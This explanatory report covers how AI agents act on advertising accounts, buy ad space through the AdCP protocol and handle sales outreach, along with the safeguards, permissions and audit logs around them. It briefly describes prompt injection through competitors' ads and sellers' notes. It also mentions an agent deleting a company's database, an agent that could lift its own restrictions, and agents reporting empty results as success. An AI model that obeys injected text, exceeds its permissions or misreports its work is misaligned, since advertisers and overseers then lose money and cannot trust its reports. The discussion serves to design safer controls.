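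Outside agents can read results and change settings, but they don't have access to the platform's delivery system, which predicts who will respond and runs the auction. Tucker Matheson of the agency Markacy told Digiday that he expected outside tools to help with analysis and creative testing but not with optimising performance, where Meta's algorithm "will always be paramount" (Digiday's *Meta opens its ad ecosystem to third-party AI tools*).

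Before the official connectors existed, some advertising executives claimed that Meta had permanently restricted their accounts after they connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Digiday notes that nobody has confirmed a link between the two. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* says the shutdowns were probably errors and the official route should be safe, though its author admits to still being nervous.

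### What agents could change in late 2026

In *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms*, Bhavin M. (2026) lists official servers from Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X, and one that Pinterest has announced. He calls read access "a convenience" and write access "a delegation". The platforms differ widely in how much they delegate. Snapchat's connector, for example, is read-only, according to Snap's *Ads MCP*. Independent programmers have also published servers that can do more than the platform's own, such as *MCP server for Google Ads with read AND write capabilities* on PyPI, a public library of Python software.

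| Connector | What an agent can change | What stops or delays a change |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 0.0.6 | Assets, video uploads and labels, but not budgets, bids, keywords or campaigns | A dry run before each write |
| Meta | Campaigns, ad sets, ads, audiences and product catalogues | New campaigns, ad sets and ads start paused; the account's owner can add rules |
| X | Campaigns, line items, targeting, audiences and ads | New campaigns and line items start paused; the user can withhold write permission |
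| Snapchat | Nothing | The whole connector is read-only |
| Unofficial Google server on PyPI | Campaigns, ad groups, keywords, ads and bids | New campaigns start paused; a dry run is optional |

A table like this goes out of date quickly. X's connector had 23 tools in August 2026 and 74 by late October. A manager who approved it in August did so before it had tools for building custom audiences or managing the pixels that track website visitors.

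Google's connector changed with even less notice. It was read-only when Google released it in October 2025. Rijo reports that version 0.0.6 added the four write tools on 2 November 2026 without an announcement, and that Google's guide, last updated three days earlier, still described the server as read-only. The guide's installation command doesn't specify a version, so it fetches the current code. A team that follows the guide expecting a read-only tool gets one that can write, unless the team turns off the new tools in a configuration file.

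Other software may act on the labels an agent applies. If the shop has an automated rule that pauses everything labelled "end of season", an agent that puts that label on the boots campaign will pause it, even though the connector gives the agent no power over campaigns.

What an agent can do depends as much on the login as on the tool list. On Meta's and X's connectors, the agent works through a person's account and can reach whatever that person can. Elevarus, a marketing agency, gives the example of a user with full rights over eight clients' ad accounts. If that user connects ChatGPT to Meta, ChatGPT can see and change all eight. Nico recommends limiting the connection to a single business portfolio during setup. Creating a separate user with access to only one account would be stricter.

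An agent can also get write permission by default. X lets users withhold this permission, and any change the agent then attempts fails with an error. This is an enforced limit because nothing the agent says can override it. But Claude Code requests every permission X's server lists unless the user edits a settings file, and X's own assistant, Grok, fills in the permissions in advance, leaving the user to delete any they don't want to grant.

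The simplest way to withhold write access from an agent is not to connect it to the advertising account. Netpeak's *Як налаштувати інтеграцію Claude з Meta Ads* (2026), a Ukrainian agency's guide, mentions the option of exporting a report and uploading the file to Claude. Claude then can't change anything in the account, but the file doesn't reflect anything that happens after the export.

### Two accounts of Meta's connector

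Published guides seem to disagree about how well Meta's connector protects an account. MCP.Directory's *Meta Ads MCP and CLI* stresses that every new campaign, ad set and ad starts paused until "a human flips them on". Nico warns that the agent's edits reach the live account immediately, with "no undo, no draft mode, no confirmation screen". He has a reason to stress this problem, because he founded AdKit, which sells a draft layer that addresses it.

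Meta's documentation settles most of the disagreement. According to Meta's *Ad creation and management*, updated in July 2026, new campaigns, ad sets and ads start paused, but a person doesn't have to go to Ads Manager to switch them on. The agent can call a tool that activates a paused campaign and "starts spending budget". Meta says the AI client, the program in which the agent runs, asks for confirmation first.

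Another tool updates existing campaigns, ad sets and ads. Meta does not promise to ask for confirmation before these updates, which fits Nico's warning. Jon Loomer Digital also describes the agent changing budgets and targeting on request. MCP.Directory's guide and Nico's differ mostly in emphasis, since the first is about new campaigns and Nico is worried about campaigns that are already running.

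MCP.Directory and Nico also disagree about permissions. MCP.Directory describes three levels (read-only, read and write, and financial) and says the user picks one, while Nico found that Meta granted four permissions together without offering a choice. Meta's *Get started*, written for developers, lists separate permissions for reading and managing ads but no financial level. The consent screen is therefore more reliable than either guide.

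Account owners can add a confirmation step themselves. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) describes "rules" that define what an agent may do on a given account. A rule can let the agent read performance data but not change budgets, or make it wait for approval. Advertisers used to set these rules one account at a time, but since September 2026 developers have been able to set them for many accounts at once through Meta's programming interface.

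Meta's software enforces the rules, so they apply even if the agent misreads its instructions. The same interface can also be used to loosen them, and Levitan and Patel suggest widening an agent's permissions as trust grows. If the agent's own software holds the credentials for changing the rules, the agent might be able to lift its own restrictions, so those credentials should be stored where it can't access them.

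The confirmation before activation is less secure because it depends on the client. PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta opened the server to any developer with a Meta app in July 2026. A developer could therefore build a client that skips the confirmation. Meta also offers a command-line tool, which people and scripts control with typed commands. Meta's *Introducing Ads CLI* (2026) describes options that suppress every prompt so that the tool can run unattended. The tool still creates everything paused, but a script can activate a campaign with the next command, perhaps only a second later and with nobody watching.

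### Why a paused start doesn't protect running campaigns

The shoe shop's request pauses running ads and raises existing bids, so a rule that new campaigns start paused doesn't apply to it. The campaigns are already active and will spend at the new bids as soon as the agent changes them. X describes its connector as "safe by default" because nothing spends money until someone activates it, but that protects only against spending by new campaigns.

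New campaigns are arguably less dangerous than running ones. People expect to review a new campaign, and a paused one spends nothing if nobody notices it. A running campaign has a budget, and its manager may not open it for days. Nico gives the example of an agent that changes a daily budget from $100 to $10,000.

Meta's ad review is unlikely to catch a budget entered with two extra zeros. Meta's *Best Practices* says that a change to an ad's content or targeting triggers a new review, while changes to the bid, budget or schedule do not. The guidance dates from 2024, but a newer version would probably make no difference, because ad review exists to check ads against Meta's policies.

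Switching off the wrong ad or campaign also costs money. The work boots ad brought in $560 a week, but pausing it looks like a saving in a report that shows only spending. Meta's connector can even delete campaigns.

Frequent edits can also keep restarting Meta's learning phase, which typically lasts for 50 results. If the shop gets ten sales a day, the phase takes five days. An agent that makes a large budget change every morning will keep it from finishing, even though each change might be sensible on its own. Brody K. told users to "remind your agent about the learning phase" when announcing the connectors.

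MCP.Directory turns this advice into a standing instruction that the agent must not edit budgets or audiences more than once in 24 hours. The instruction is worth including, but an agent that loses track of it, or of when it last made a change, can still edit the budget twice in an hour. A rule that blocks all budget changes is less flexible but more reliable.

### Dry runs, and who confirms them

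Each of the four write tools in Google's connector begins with a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. The agent has to make a second call to carry out the change. The two steps are linked by a checksum, a short code calculated from a piece of data. A different change would produce a different code, so the checksum can stop an agent from previewing one headline and then publishing another.

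A dry run is not evidence that a person read the preview. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists an unofficial Google Ads server whose tool for adding keywords does a dry run by default. To make the change, the agent calls the tool again with "confirm" set to true, a value that the agent fills in itself. The PyPI server's safeguard is even weaker, because it does a dry run only if someone asks for one.

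Human review therefore has to come from the client software, which can pause and show the user each call before sending it. Netpeak notes that what Claude can do in an account depends on both the permissions and these confirmation settings. A user who tires of confirming calls can often turn the requests off, in which case the previews continue but only the agent sees them.

Even if no one reviews it, a dry run catches commands that the platform would reject, such as a sitelink (an extra link below an ad) with no web address. It also gives a careful user something specific to approve, which is much better than the agent's own summary of what it plans to do.

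MCP.Directory passes on advice from a team that makes ad-uploading software to use the chat connector for analysis and the command-line tool for execution. A good argument for this is that a person can read the agent's script before it runs. If the script raises three named bids to three stated amounts, the software will run only those commands. This restores the predictability of the old automated rules but gives up some of the agent's flexibility.

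### Mistakes that look like success

Practitioners who write about these connectors mostly offer warnings, and documented losses are scarce. Nico's most dramatic case, in which an agent deleted a company's database in May 2026, did not involve advertising. The smaller faults he encountered while using Meta's connector are more informative because they show how an agent can be confidently wrong without any obvious error.

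Nico found that a login lasts about 60 days and can then expire without warning, after which the tools return empty results. If a shop's login has expired and it asks for ads with a click rate below 0.3%, the agent receives an empty list. It may then report that every ad meets that threshold, and a shop hoping for that answer has no reason to doubt it.

Long sessions cause a different problem. One request to audit an account filled 27% of Claude's context because Meta's server returned far more data than the request required. Nico claims, without giving a measurement, that an agent's performance can drop by half over a session. Monday's figures could plausibly get mixed up with Wednesday's when both are in the same conversation. He advises disconnecting the tool between sessions.

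Meta also limits how many calls an account can make each hour, which Nico estimates at roughly 200. An agent working through a large account may hit the limit after pausing the weak ads but before raising the bids on the strong ones. The full plan was reasonable, but stopping there only cuts the shop's advertising. The agent's last step, checking the result, matters most in a case like this, but it requires more calls. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* includes a tool that reads the account's activity log, which a person or a second agent could use to see where the first agent stopped.

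Agents can also make errors because of text that other people wrote. Meta warns developers that an agent may obey malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages it reads, an attack known as prompt injection, and can then use any tool its permissions allow. Marketing agents read a lot of text from outside sources. For example, Meta's connector has a tool for searching other companies' ads, so an agent studying a competitor reads text the competitor wrote. Meta advises giving an agent read-only access unless it needs to make changes.

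Vendors emphasise speed. AdManage, which makes ad management software, tested Meta's connector on an account with 270 ads. The agent found every ad in 2.4 seconds and produced five recommendations in under five seconds, and Meta published these results with its announcement. AdManage did not report whether the recommendations were good, which a media buyer would need much longer to judge.

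## Agents that buy and sell advertising space

An agent that connects to an ad account uses one platform's tools under that platform's rules. Some agents instead deal with software on the other side of a sale. A buyer agent looks for advertising space on behalf of an advertiser, and a seller agent offers space on behalf of a publisher, such as a magazine or a streaming service.

### Direct deals and auctions

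Suppose the shoe shop wants to advertise boots on a hiking magazine's website. In a direct purchase between people, someone at the shop emails the magazine a brief with the budget, the dates and the readers the shop wants to reach. A salesperson checks what space is free and offers 500,000 showings at $20 per thousand, for a total of $10,000. They haggle, and the shop signs an insertion order, a contract that lists the placements, dates and price. The magazine's staff check the shop's ad image, copy the order into the ad server, the software that picks an ad for each page view, and send a report when the campaign ends.

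People check the price, the contract and the picture separately, so they have several chances to notice a mistake. The process can take days, and much of the work is retyping.

Programmatic auctions automated a different part of the market. When someone opens a page, the publisher's software sends a description of the ad space and the visitor to many buyers' systems. Each system can bid, and the winner's ad appears in a fraction of a second. The group behind OpenRTB, a common format for these messages, first met in November 2010, according to IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.4* (2016). These auctions need no salesperson, but they sell one showing at a time, which makes them a poor way to sell something unusual, such as sponsorship of the magazine's trail guide.

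Buyer and seller agents automate the conversation that leads to a direct deal. VideoWeek (2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks in ordinary language for a particular audience on a publisher's pages, instead of building that audience in a buying platform. Publishers could also use agents to sell the kinds of ad space that programmatic tools handle badly.

### The Ad Context Protocol, step by step

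Agents built by different companies need a shared format for offers and orders. The Ad Context Protocol, or AdCP, is an open standard for this that works over MCP or A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. A group that included Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic launched it on 15 October 2025, as PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards* reports. By June 2026 it had reached version 3.1. AdCP's guide to media buying gives the main tasks and their typical response times:

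| Step | Task | What happens | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | get_products | The buyer agent describes the campaign, and the seller agent returns matching products | About a minute |
| Selection | get_products again, if needed | The buyer agent compares the offers and can ask for changes | About a minute |
| Purchase | create_media_buy | The buyer agent orders products, with a budget for each | Minutes to days |
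| Creative approval | sync_creatives | The buyer agent uploads the ads, and the publisher can review them | Minutes to days |
| Activation | None | The campaign starts once it has ads and the start date arrives | Depends on the start date |
| Reporting | get_media_buy_delivery | The seller agent returns showings, clicks and spending | About a minute |

The brief can mix free text with fixed fields. The shop's agent might write "hikers in Ohio, weekends only, for a winter boot launch" and enter a budget range separately. The reply lists each product's prices, accepted ad formats and targeting options. Some products have a fixed price and others a minimum bid, so an agreement between agents can still lead to an auction.

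During selection, the seller may return a proposal instead of a list. AdCP's *Release Notes* for version 3.1 distinguish a draft, which needs another round before anyone can buy it, from a committed proposal, which holds the price and terms until it expires. The seller commits by finalising the proposal, and the buyer accepts it by calling create_media_buy, so anyone at the shop who wants to approve the deal must do so before that call. The order has optional fields for some of the older paperwork, namely a purchase order number and acceptance of an insertion order.

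There is no separate command to start a campaign. A new order is either waiting for ads, waiting for its start date or "active", which means the ads are already running. If the shop's agent attaches ads and asks for the earliest possible start, the campaign may begin as soon as the magazine accepts the order and the ads. A later start date would give someone at the shop time to look at the order and cancel it. Meta's connector, by contrast, creates every campaign paused.

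After the campaign starts, the buyer can send the seller a performance score, where 1.0 means the results were as expected and 1.2 means they were better. The seller can use this score to adjust delivery, but the seller also supplies the delivery figures.

### Completed, working and submitted

PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol AdCP launches for advertising automation* describes three states a task could be in at launch. "Completed" meant the result was ready, "working" meant it should arrive within 120 seconds, and "submitted" meant it could take hours or days.

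The protocol's official software library now handles seven outcomes, according to AdCP (2026). The four additions are "failed", "input-required" (the other agent has a question), "deferred" and "governance-denied" (a check against the advertiser's plan failed). When the outcome is "deferred", the buyer's software hands the decision to a person or another system, according to AdCP's instructions for programmers.

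A publisher's staff are most likely to be involved while a task is "submitted", but AdCP's *Interface SyncCreativesSubmitted* lists other reasons for that status, such as a seller that processes uploads in batches. A shop whose ads have been "submitted" since yesterday can't tell from the status alone whether they are with a reviewer or in a queue. The seller can attach an explanation, but the same page warns buyers not to trust it, because a hostile seller could hide instructions for the buyer's agent in the text.

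Slow answers also create a risk of buying twice. Each order carries a unique key, so if the connection drops and the shop's software resends the same order, the magazine's system recognises the key and returns the original answer. But if the agent plans again and decides to spend $9,500 instead of $10,000, the protocol treats this as a new order with a new key. Unless the agent or a person first checks what happened to the original, the shop could end up with both orders and a bill for $19,500. Scope3 advises developers to store the task's number with the original request, so that a person can still trace the order if the buyer's software crashes.

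### Where a person may have to approve

On the selling side, the publisher decides whether its staff review orders. Prebid, an open-source advertising community, maintains the reference version of the seller agent. The example publisher in Prebid's *Campaign Lifecycle Tutorial* accepts budgets from $500 to $1 million and has turned on review of both campaigns and ads.

According to Prebid's *Workflow Tools*, an order under review can wait with the status "requires_approval", and agents can interact with the approval process. The page also describes a tool for completing approval tasks. A publisher that wants a salesperson to read each order should therefore check which logins can use that tool.

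On the buying side, the shop can register a campaign plan with separate software called a governance agent. AdCP's governance guide describes a plan with a total budget, a split between channels and the policies that apply. The shop can require human review of every action under the plan, and the requirement turns on automatically if any policy calls for it. The governance agent checks a proposed purchase twice, once before the buyer agent looks for space and once before it buys. The seller has to request the second check itself, with its own credentials, so a faulty buyer agent can't bypass it by claiming to have approval.

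This could work as an enforced limit, because the check happens outside the buyer agent. But campaign governance was still experimental in version 3.0, and sellers choose whether to support it. The check also covers only what the plan contains, so if nobody wrote "weekends only" in it, the governance agent has no basis for rejecting an order for the whole week.

The budget limit also depends on accurate reporting, because the plan's remaining budget goes down when someone reports a completed purchase. Suppose the shop authorises $15,000 and its agent places a $10,000 order but fails to report it. A governance agent that relied on reports alone would still calculate that $15,000 was available and could approve a second $10,000 order.

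### Agents inside the auction

IAB Tech Lab, the standards body that publishes OpenRTB, opened its Agentic RTB (real-time bidding) Framework for public comment from 13 November 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens Agentic RTB Framework for container based advertising* (2025). In February 2026, IAB Tech Lab released code that implements version 1.0 in *Agentic RTB Framework* (2026).

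The framework lets one company run its software inside another company's auction system. Normally, an auction system that needs a fraud check sends a message across the internet and waits for the answer. Under the framework, as PPC Land describes it, the fraud-checking company packages its software in a container, a sealed bundle that the auction's host runs in its own data centre. The container can't connect to outside networks. It receives part of each bid request and proposes changes, and the host decides which to apply.

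The main benefit is speed. Anthony Katsur, the Tech Lab's chief executive, told MediaPost in *Tech Lab Unveils Framework For Agentic Media Buying* that a round trip for a bid now takes about 600 to 800 milliseconds and that the framework could cut this by as much as 80%, to between 120 and 160 milliseconds. The estimate comes from the framework's own publisher. A person could not review a bid in time at either speed.

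An "agent" in this framework can be an ordinary pricing formula in a container, with no language model or multi-step planning. If a misplaced decimal point makes the formula value a thousand showings at $200 instead of $20, only a limit set beforehand can stop the bid. The advertiser can build a maximum price into the formula before handing it over, and the host can refuse changes above a certain size. Relying on the host alone is risky because a host that earns a share of each sale has little reason to reject a high bid.

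### Evidence of live purchases

Evidence that agents are completing real purchases is much weaker than the detailed specifications might suggest. BidCliq, a vendor with an online course on agent trading, describes a purchase in October 2025 in which a buyer's agent and a publisher's agent agreed on space, price and terms and booked the deal without a human passing messages between them. It is unclear what people approved, since someone could still have set the budget beforehand, checked the order and reviewed the ad.

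Mobile Marketing Reads' *Ad Tech Leaders Launch Open ‘Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)’* reports that in early demonstrations by Scope3 and the advertising software company Swivel, agents negotiated over available space, adjusted spending and logged each step. AdCP allowed for manual approval before a deal became final. But a demonstration shows only that the software can handle a particular purchase, and a company can choose an easy one.

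In AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand*, PubMatic's representative, Dozeman, was asked whether agents were handling whole deals and said that "aspects of an overall campaign" were being tested. PubMatic itself had concentrated on troubleshooting, which doesn't require an agent to commit anyone's money. PubMatic helped launch the protocol, so it had good reason to mention a completed campaign if it had one.

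Some companies offer seller agents for ordinary use. Dappier, for example, hosts one with nine tools that any buyer's agent can use to find Dappier's advertising space and create a campaign. This shows that advertisers can buy this way, but not how many have.

### The dispute over the protocol

Supporters of AdCP expect less manual work and fewer companies between advertiser and publisher. A spokesperson for the consortium told Digiday that agents deal directly with sellers and their ad servers, which makes the purchases "true direct buys" and more transparent than current auctions. This claim is plausible when the hiking magazine runs its own seller agent, but less convincing when a seller agent represents many publishers, because the shop is then dealing with an intermediary again.

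Critics doubted from the start that the industry needed another protocol when it underused the ones it had. Katsur, one of the sceptics, said the industry did not need "another industry trade group", and he released the Agentic RTB Framework a month after AdCP's launch, according to The Current (2025). But AdCP and the framework mostly do different jobs. Vastlint's *What is AdCP, and where does VAST fit?* explains that AdCP arranges deals while OpenRTB still runs the auctions. The Tech Lab's framework changes what happens inside those auctions. A publisher could use both but would have to maintain two sets of software.

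Digiday quotes some sceptics who also called AdCP a power grab by its founders, and supporters who replied that it was "ownerless by design". The protocol now belongs to AgenticAdvertising.Org, a trade association in which brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers have equal voting weight. Prebid, a separate organisation, maintains the reference seller agent. These arrangements make it harder for one company to take control, but companies can still decline to join. In comments to Digiday, Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish publisher Ekstra Bladet asked, "what about Google?" He said his technical team liked the ideas but thought the protocol was "miles away" from the adoption it needed.

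When an agent tells the magazine that it is buying for the shoe shop, the magazine needs to know whether the shop authorised it. Version 3.1 of AdCP lets a brand publish a file on its website that names who may act for it, for how long and for what purposes. The file can also list an agency as the brand's manager, but AdCP's rules forbid sellers to treat that entry as authorisation. The magazine can use the file to spot an impostor, but not to tell whether a genuine agent has misunderstood its instructions.

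### What each side's log can prove

Suppose the shop tells its agent to advertise only on weekends. The agent includes this instruction in the brief but leaves it out of the order, so the magazine spreads the $10,000 evenly over the week. About $7,100 of it pays for weekday ads.

The shop's log can show the original instruction, the brief and the order, and the magazine's log can show what its agent received and what it then did. Digiday reports that Swivel's seller agent records every exchange with buyer agents and everything it creates in the publisher's ad server. If the two logs match, they prove that the limit was in the brief but missing from the order. The companies would still have to work out from their contract whether the brief was part of the deal.

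A structured term would make this kind of mistake less likely. Fluency's example is a limit of five showings per person per week. With AdCP, the buyer agent can send the limit as a term that the seller's software can read and enforce. If the limit were written in a free-text note, each seller agent might interpret it differently or ignore it.

Disputes are harder to resolve when the logs differ. If the shop's copy of the order includes the weekend limit and the magazine's copy does not, either company could have lost or altered the text. The governance agent's records may help, because the buyer's side and the seller can each submit the full order for checking. Comparing the two submissions would show whether the order changed along the way. But the governance agent works for the buyer, so the magazine may not accept its records as neutral.

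Signatures and digital fingerprints make some records harder to fake:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approval token | The governance agent issued an approval for this purchase | Whether the plan reflected what the shop wanted |
| Plan fingerprint | Which version of the plan the governance agent checked | Whether the buyer agent understood the shop's instruction |
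| Order history | When the order changed, and which account changed it | Why the agent made the change |

The buyer must send the signed token with the order, and the seller must keep it, but AdCP's documentation makes verifying the signature optional for the seller. A magazine that never verified the token can show that it received one, but may not find out that the token was invalid until there is a dispute.

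The fingerprint works like the checksum in Google's connector, but it covers the whole plan. The magazine can check it only by recalculating it from the plan, which contains the shop's total budget. The protocol normally keeps that figure from sellers, who may not offer their lowest price if they know the shop has $50,000 to spend. The shop could instead show the plan to an auditor both companies trust.

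AdCP's open-source licence lets people read and reuse the code. It doesn't make a company keep complete logs or store them until a dispute arises, although supporters also told Digiday that any implementation has to handle audit trails because AdCP is open source.

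## Sales agents that contact and answer customers

A sales agent contacts or answers potential customers on a business's behalf. If it makes a mistake about a price or a refund, customers may believe it and act on it the same day. When a buyer agent leaves a term out of an order, by contrast, the two companies can compare their logs and settle the bill.

### From finding a lead to closing a sale

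Suppose the shoe shop starts selling work boots in bulk to building firms. A salesperson would look for firms that are hiring, research them, write to whoever buys their safety gear, answer objections, arrange a call and agree a price. Vendors now sell agents for most of this work. The table shows how their product documents divide it. These documents are more useful for learning what businesses can hand over than how many have done so.

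| Step | What the agent does | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find a lead | Looks for companies that seem ready to buy, and for the right people there | The agent, within criteria a person sets |
| Research it | Reads customer records, news and websites | The agent |
| Write a message | Drafts an email and any follow-ups | A person, until the business turns review off |
| Answer questions and objections | Replies using the company's documents | The agent |
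| Book a meeting | Offers free times from a salesperson's calendar | The agent |
| Quote a price or close the sale | Can repeat published prices | A salesperson, for anything negotiable |

HubSpot, which makes customer-record software, sells a prospecting agent that covers the first three steps and can include a meeting link. A test version of the agent can detect companies that show chosen "buying signals" and pick contacts at those companies. According to Rework, a software vendor's site, a Salesforce agent finds new contacts and keeps emailing them until they book a meeting or the agent rules them out. Microsoft's equivalent leaves more to the salesperson. It researches each lead and recommends whether to pursue it, and Microsoft says the drafted email appears only if the salesperson chooses to go ahead.

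HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent* (updated in May 2026) describes two settings a business can choose between for the emails the agent writes, "Review before sending" and "Send automatically". HubSpot suggests reviewing drafts first and switching to automatic sending once the quality seems good enough. Volume also pushes businesses toward automatic sending, because the agent can send 1,000 emails a day, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to read them.

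Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, includes a sales agent that answers product questions, handles objections and books meetings, according to Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Development Implementation Guide*. In one Salesforce demonstration, the agent answers a lead's email using a pricing guide that the business uploaded. The agent can therefore quote listed prices, but it doesn't negotiate them. A person generally closes the sale. At the Brazilian bank Agibank, the agent passes the chat and the customer's questions to a sales representative, who closes the deal, though Salesforce reports that the bank expects to give the agent more of the job over time.

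Google's Business Agent for Leads, announced in May (PPC Land, 2026), replaces the form in an ad that asks for a name and phone number with a chat. The agent runs on Gemini and draws its answers from the advertiser's website, according to The Keyword, so it could quote outdated prices from an old page. Google's related agent for retailers may start answering customers before the retailer has prepared it, because customers see a standard Google-branded version until the retailer finishes customising it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center Business Agent*.

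### Compared with email sequences and scripted chatbots

Sales teams were automating follow-up long before language models. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, describes a tool for building "cadences", in which a person decides in advance what happens at each step. If the shop sent the same four emails to 1,000 building firms, someone could check everything by reading four texts, but an agent that writes to each firm individually could produce 4,000 different emails.

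HubSpot's "scheduled" outreach sends AI-written emails on a fixed timetable, while its "adaptive" outreach changes both timing and content according to how the person responds.

A scripted chatbot chooses from answers that somebody wrote beforehand. If an answer is wrong, anyone with the script can find it and correct it for every future customer. The chatbot is weakest on questions nobody expected, such as whether a pair of boots fits over an ankle brace. Phil Mui, in *Agentforce’s Agent Graph*, adds that scripts are hard to maintain because a new product line may require changing the rules in many of them. Mui runs engineering for Agentforce and so has a product to sell, but businesses that have kept a large script up to date will recognise the problem.

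### Which email limits hold

HubSpot lets a business set its sales agent's sending hours, a minimum gap between emails, a maximum number of emails per enrolment and a list of people to exclude. The agent stops emailing a contact who replies or books a meeting, and it can't email anyone who has unsubscribed or marked an earlier message as spam.

HubSpot also caps outreach to people who show no interest at three emails in 90 days, but it is unclear whether custom instructions can override this cap. One passage of its help page says the cap applies "regardless of custom instructions", while another says they can override it at the business's own risk. Until the shop has tested the cap, it is safer to treat it as a default that an instruction might remove.

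Adaptive outreach ends after 30 days, but the same page explains how to build a workflow that re-enrols people who haven't replied. HubSpot recommends limiting the number of re-enrolments. A business that ignores this advice could keep re-enrolling a contact who never replies indefinitely, and only the uncertain cap would prevent more emails.

The emails come from a real employee's address and carry a signature that the business set up. The employee must permit this, but the recipient may reasonably assume that the employee wrote the message.

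### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It records 45 items about each, using public sources. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four developers sent substantive comments. Thirteen of the entries are business platforms, including Agentforce and HubSpot's Breeze, the family that the prospecting agent belongs to. The Index excludes agents that do only one kind of job, so it describes these platforms as a whole rather than their sales agents in particular.

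For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the business using them, so the shop would have to find out what the law requires and add the notice itself.

Safety information was also scarce. The business platforms had no public information for 69 of 104 safety items (66%), compared with 44% for chat assistants. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues also found that builder platforms such as Salesforce's tend to offer optional safeguards and provide little information about built-in ones.

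A product may have safeguards that its documentation doesn't mention. The Index lists Breeze among four products with no documented way to stop an agent, but HubSpot's help page of May 2026 explains how to remove a contact and turn off the prospecting agent for an entire account. HubSpot may have added these instructions later, or the researchers may have missed them.

The Index rates autonomy on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues. It places Breeze between levels 1 and 3 while a person is designing an agent, and at level 5 once events trigger that agent automatically. Breeze's actions require approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues consider Breeze's reach limited because it works mostly with a company's own records and tools. This is less reassuring for the prospecting agent, whose job is to email people outside the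 company.

### Instructions and fixed code

Suppose the shop will give up to 10% off orders of 50 pairs or more. It can instruct the language model, "Never offer more than 10%." The model processes this instruction along with everything the customer has said, and usually follows it. But in its guide for software architects, Salesforce describes even an instruction to "always run" a particular action as "a suggestion", which the model may ignore.

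The shop can instead put the rule in code that runs outside the model. In Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents, it could work like this:

1. The code reads the order, which is 60 pairs at $140, or $8,400.
2. It calculates the largest discount allowed, which is $840.
3. If the customer has asked for more than that, the platform removes the discount tool from the list the model can use.
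4. The model explains the result in its own words, and the code transfers the customer to a salesperson.

The rule is an enforced limit because the model can't call a tool that isn't on its list. A customer can't change the third step by pleading, threatening or claiming to be related to the owner.

In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the code checks the accounts, the amount, the limit and the balance before the transfer tool becomes available. If the amount is over the limit, the model offers to transfer the maximum, split the sum into several transfers or refer the customer to support. Splitting the sum is possible because the code enforces the rule exactly as written, and a limit on each transfer doesn't limit the total. Similarly, if a shop capped discounts at $500 an order, a customer could get more than $500 in discounts by placing five orders.

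If the agent can use the discount tool only when "manager approved" is true, but the model decides whether it is true, a persuasive customer can unlock the tool by claiming to have the manager's approval. Salesforce therefore advises letting only code set such a value. Code can also repeat an action by mistake. One block of Agent Script runs again after every tool call, so a command placed there to email a voucher could send several in one conversation.

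The larger gap is that removing a tool limits what the agent can do but not what it can write. The model might still tell the building firm "I can give you 25% off", a discount worth $2,100, even though it can't apply it. Salesforce lists a check that compares the agent's output with the data it retrieved, but that check itself calls a language model. For prices, a stronger safeguard is to have code write the quotation and not let the model write any figures. This makes the conversation stiffer, which may be acceptable if it prevents a mistaken $2,100 discount.

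Salesforce recognises that these methods can be combined. A guide by Olfa Kharrat, a Salesforce product director, describes six levels of control, from an agent without instructions at level 1 to a fixed script at level 6. Higher levels mean tighter control, the reverse of the autonomy scale, so a level 5 agent here is one of the most restricted.

### Why Salesforce added more fixed logic

Earlier versions of Agentforce let the model make every decision as the conversation went along. Salesforce announced Agent Script as a pilot in October 2025, with a public test version planned for November (Winkelmeyer, 2025). It made Agent Script generally available in February 2026.

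Its architects' guide gives several reasons for the change. The same request could take different routes on different days, so an agent that passed a test might fail with customers, and nobody could reliably reproduce the failure. This also made audits difficult, because a company in a regulated industry has to show which steps it followed. Agents lost track of the steps a customer had completed and asked for them again. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model, which added to the cost.

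Mui also describes the problem of "goal drift". A home builder's agent is helping someone complete an enquiry form but loses track of it when the person asks about the weather in Austin. Developers responded by repeatedly rewriting their instructions, which he calls "doom-prompting". The new design records the customer's place in the process outside the model, so the agent can answer the question and return to the form.

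Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* admits that the company's first agents "didn’t always behave as intended", even with detailed prompts. Vendors rarely volunteer this, although Salesforce was by then selling the remedy. The company also has a broader commercial interest in the argument. Its *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) explains that the fixed logic comes from its Customer 360 applications, the kind of business software it sold before agents. Still, the faults the guide describes are specific enough to be believable, and customers could check for them in their own logs.

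Journalists reported the change as a loss of confidence. Holmes and McLaughlin first reported it in December 2025 in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, disputed this reading in an interview with Thomas Morgan, *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said the company had always considered the model insufficient on its own, and that 90% consistency was "not okay" in finance or healthcare.

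The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance, since both executives think the model can't be relied on to follow a complex procedure. Even a model that got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a five-step procedure correctly only 59% of the time.

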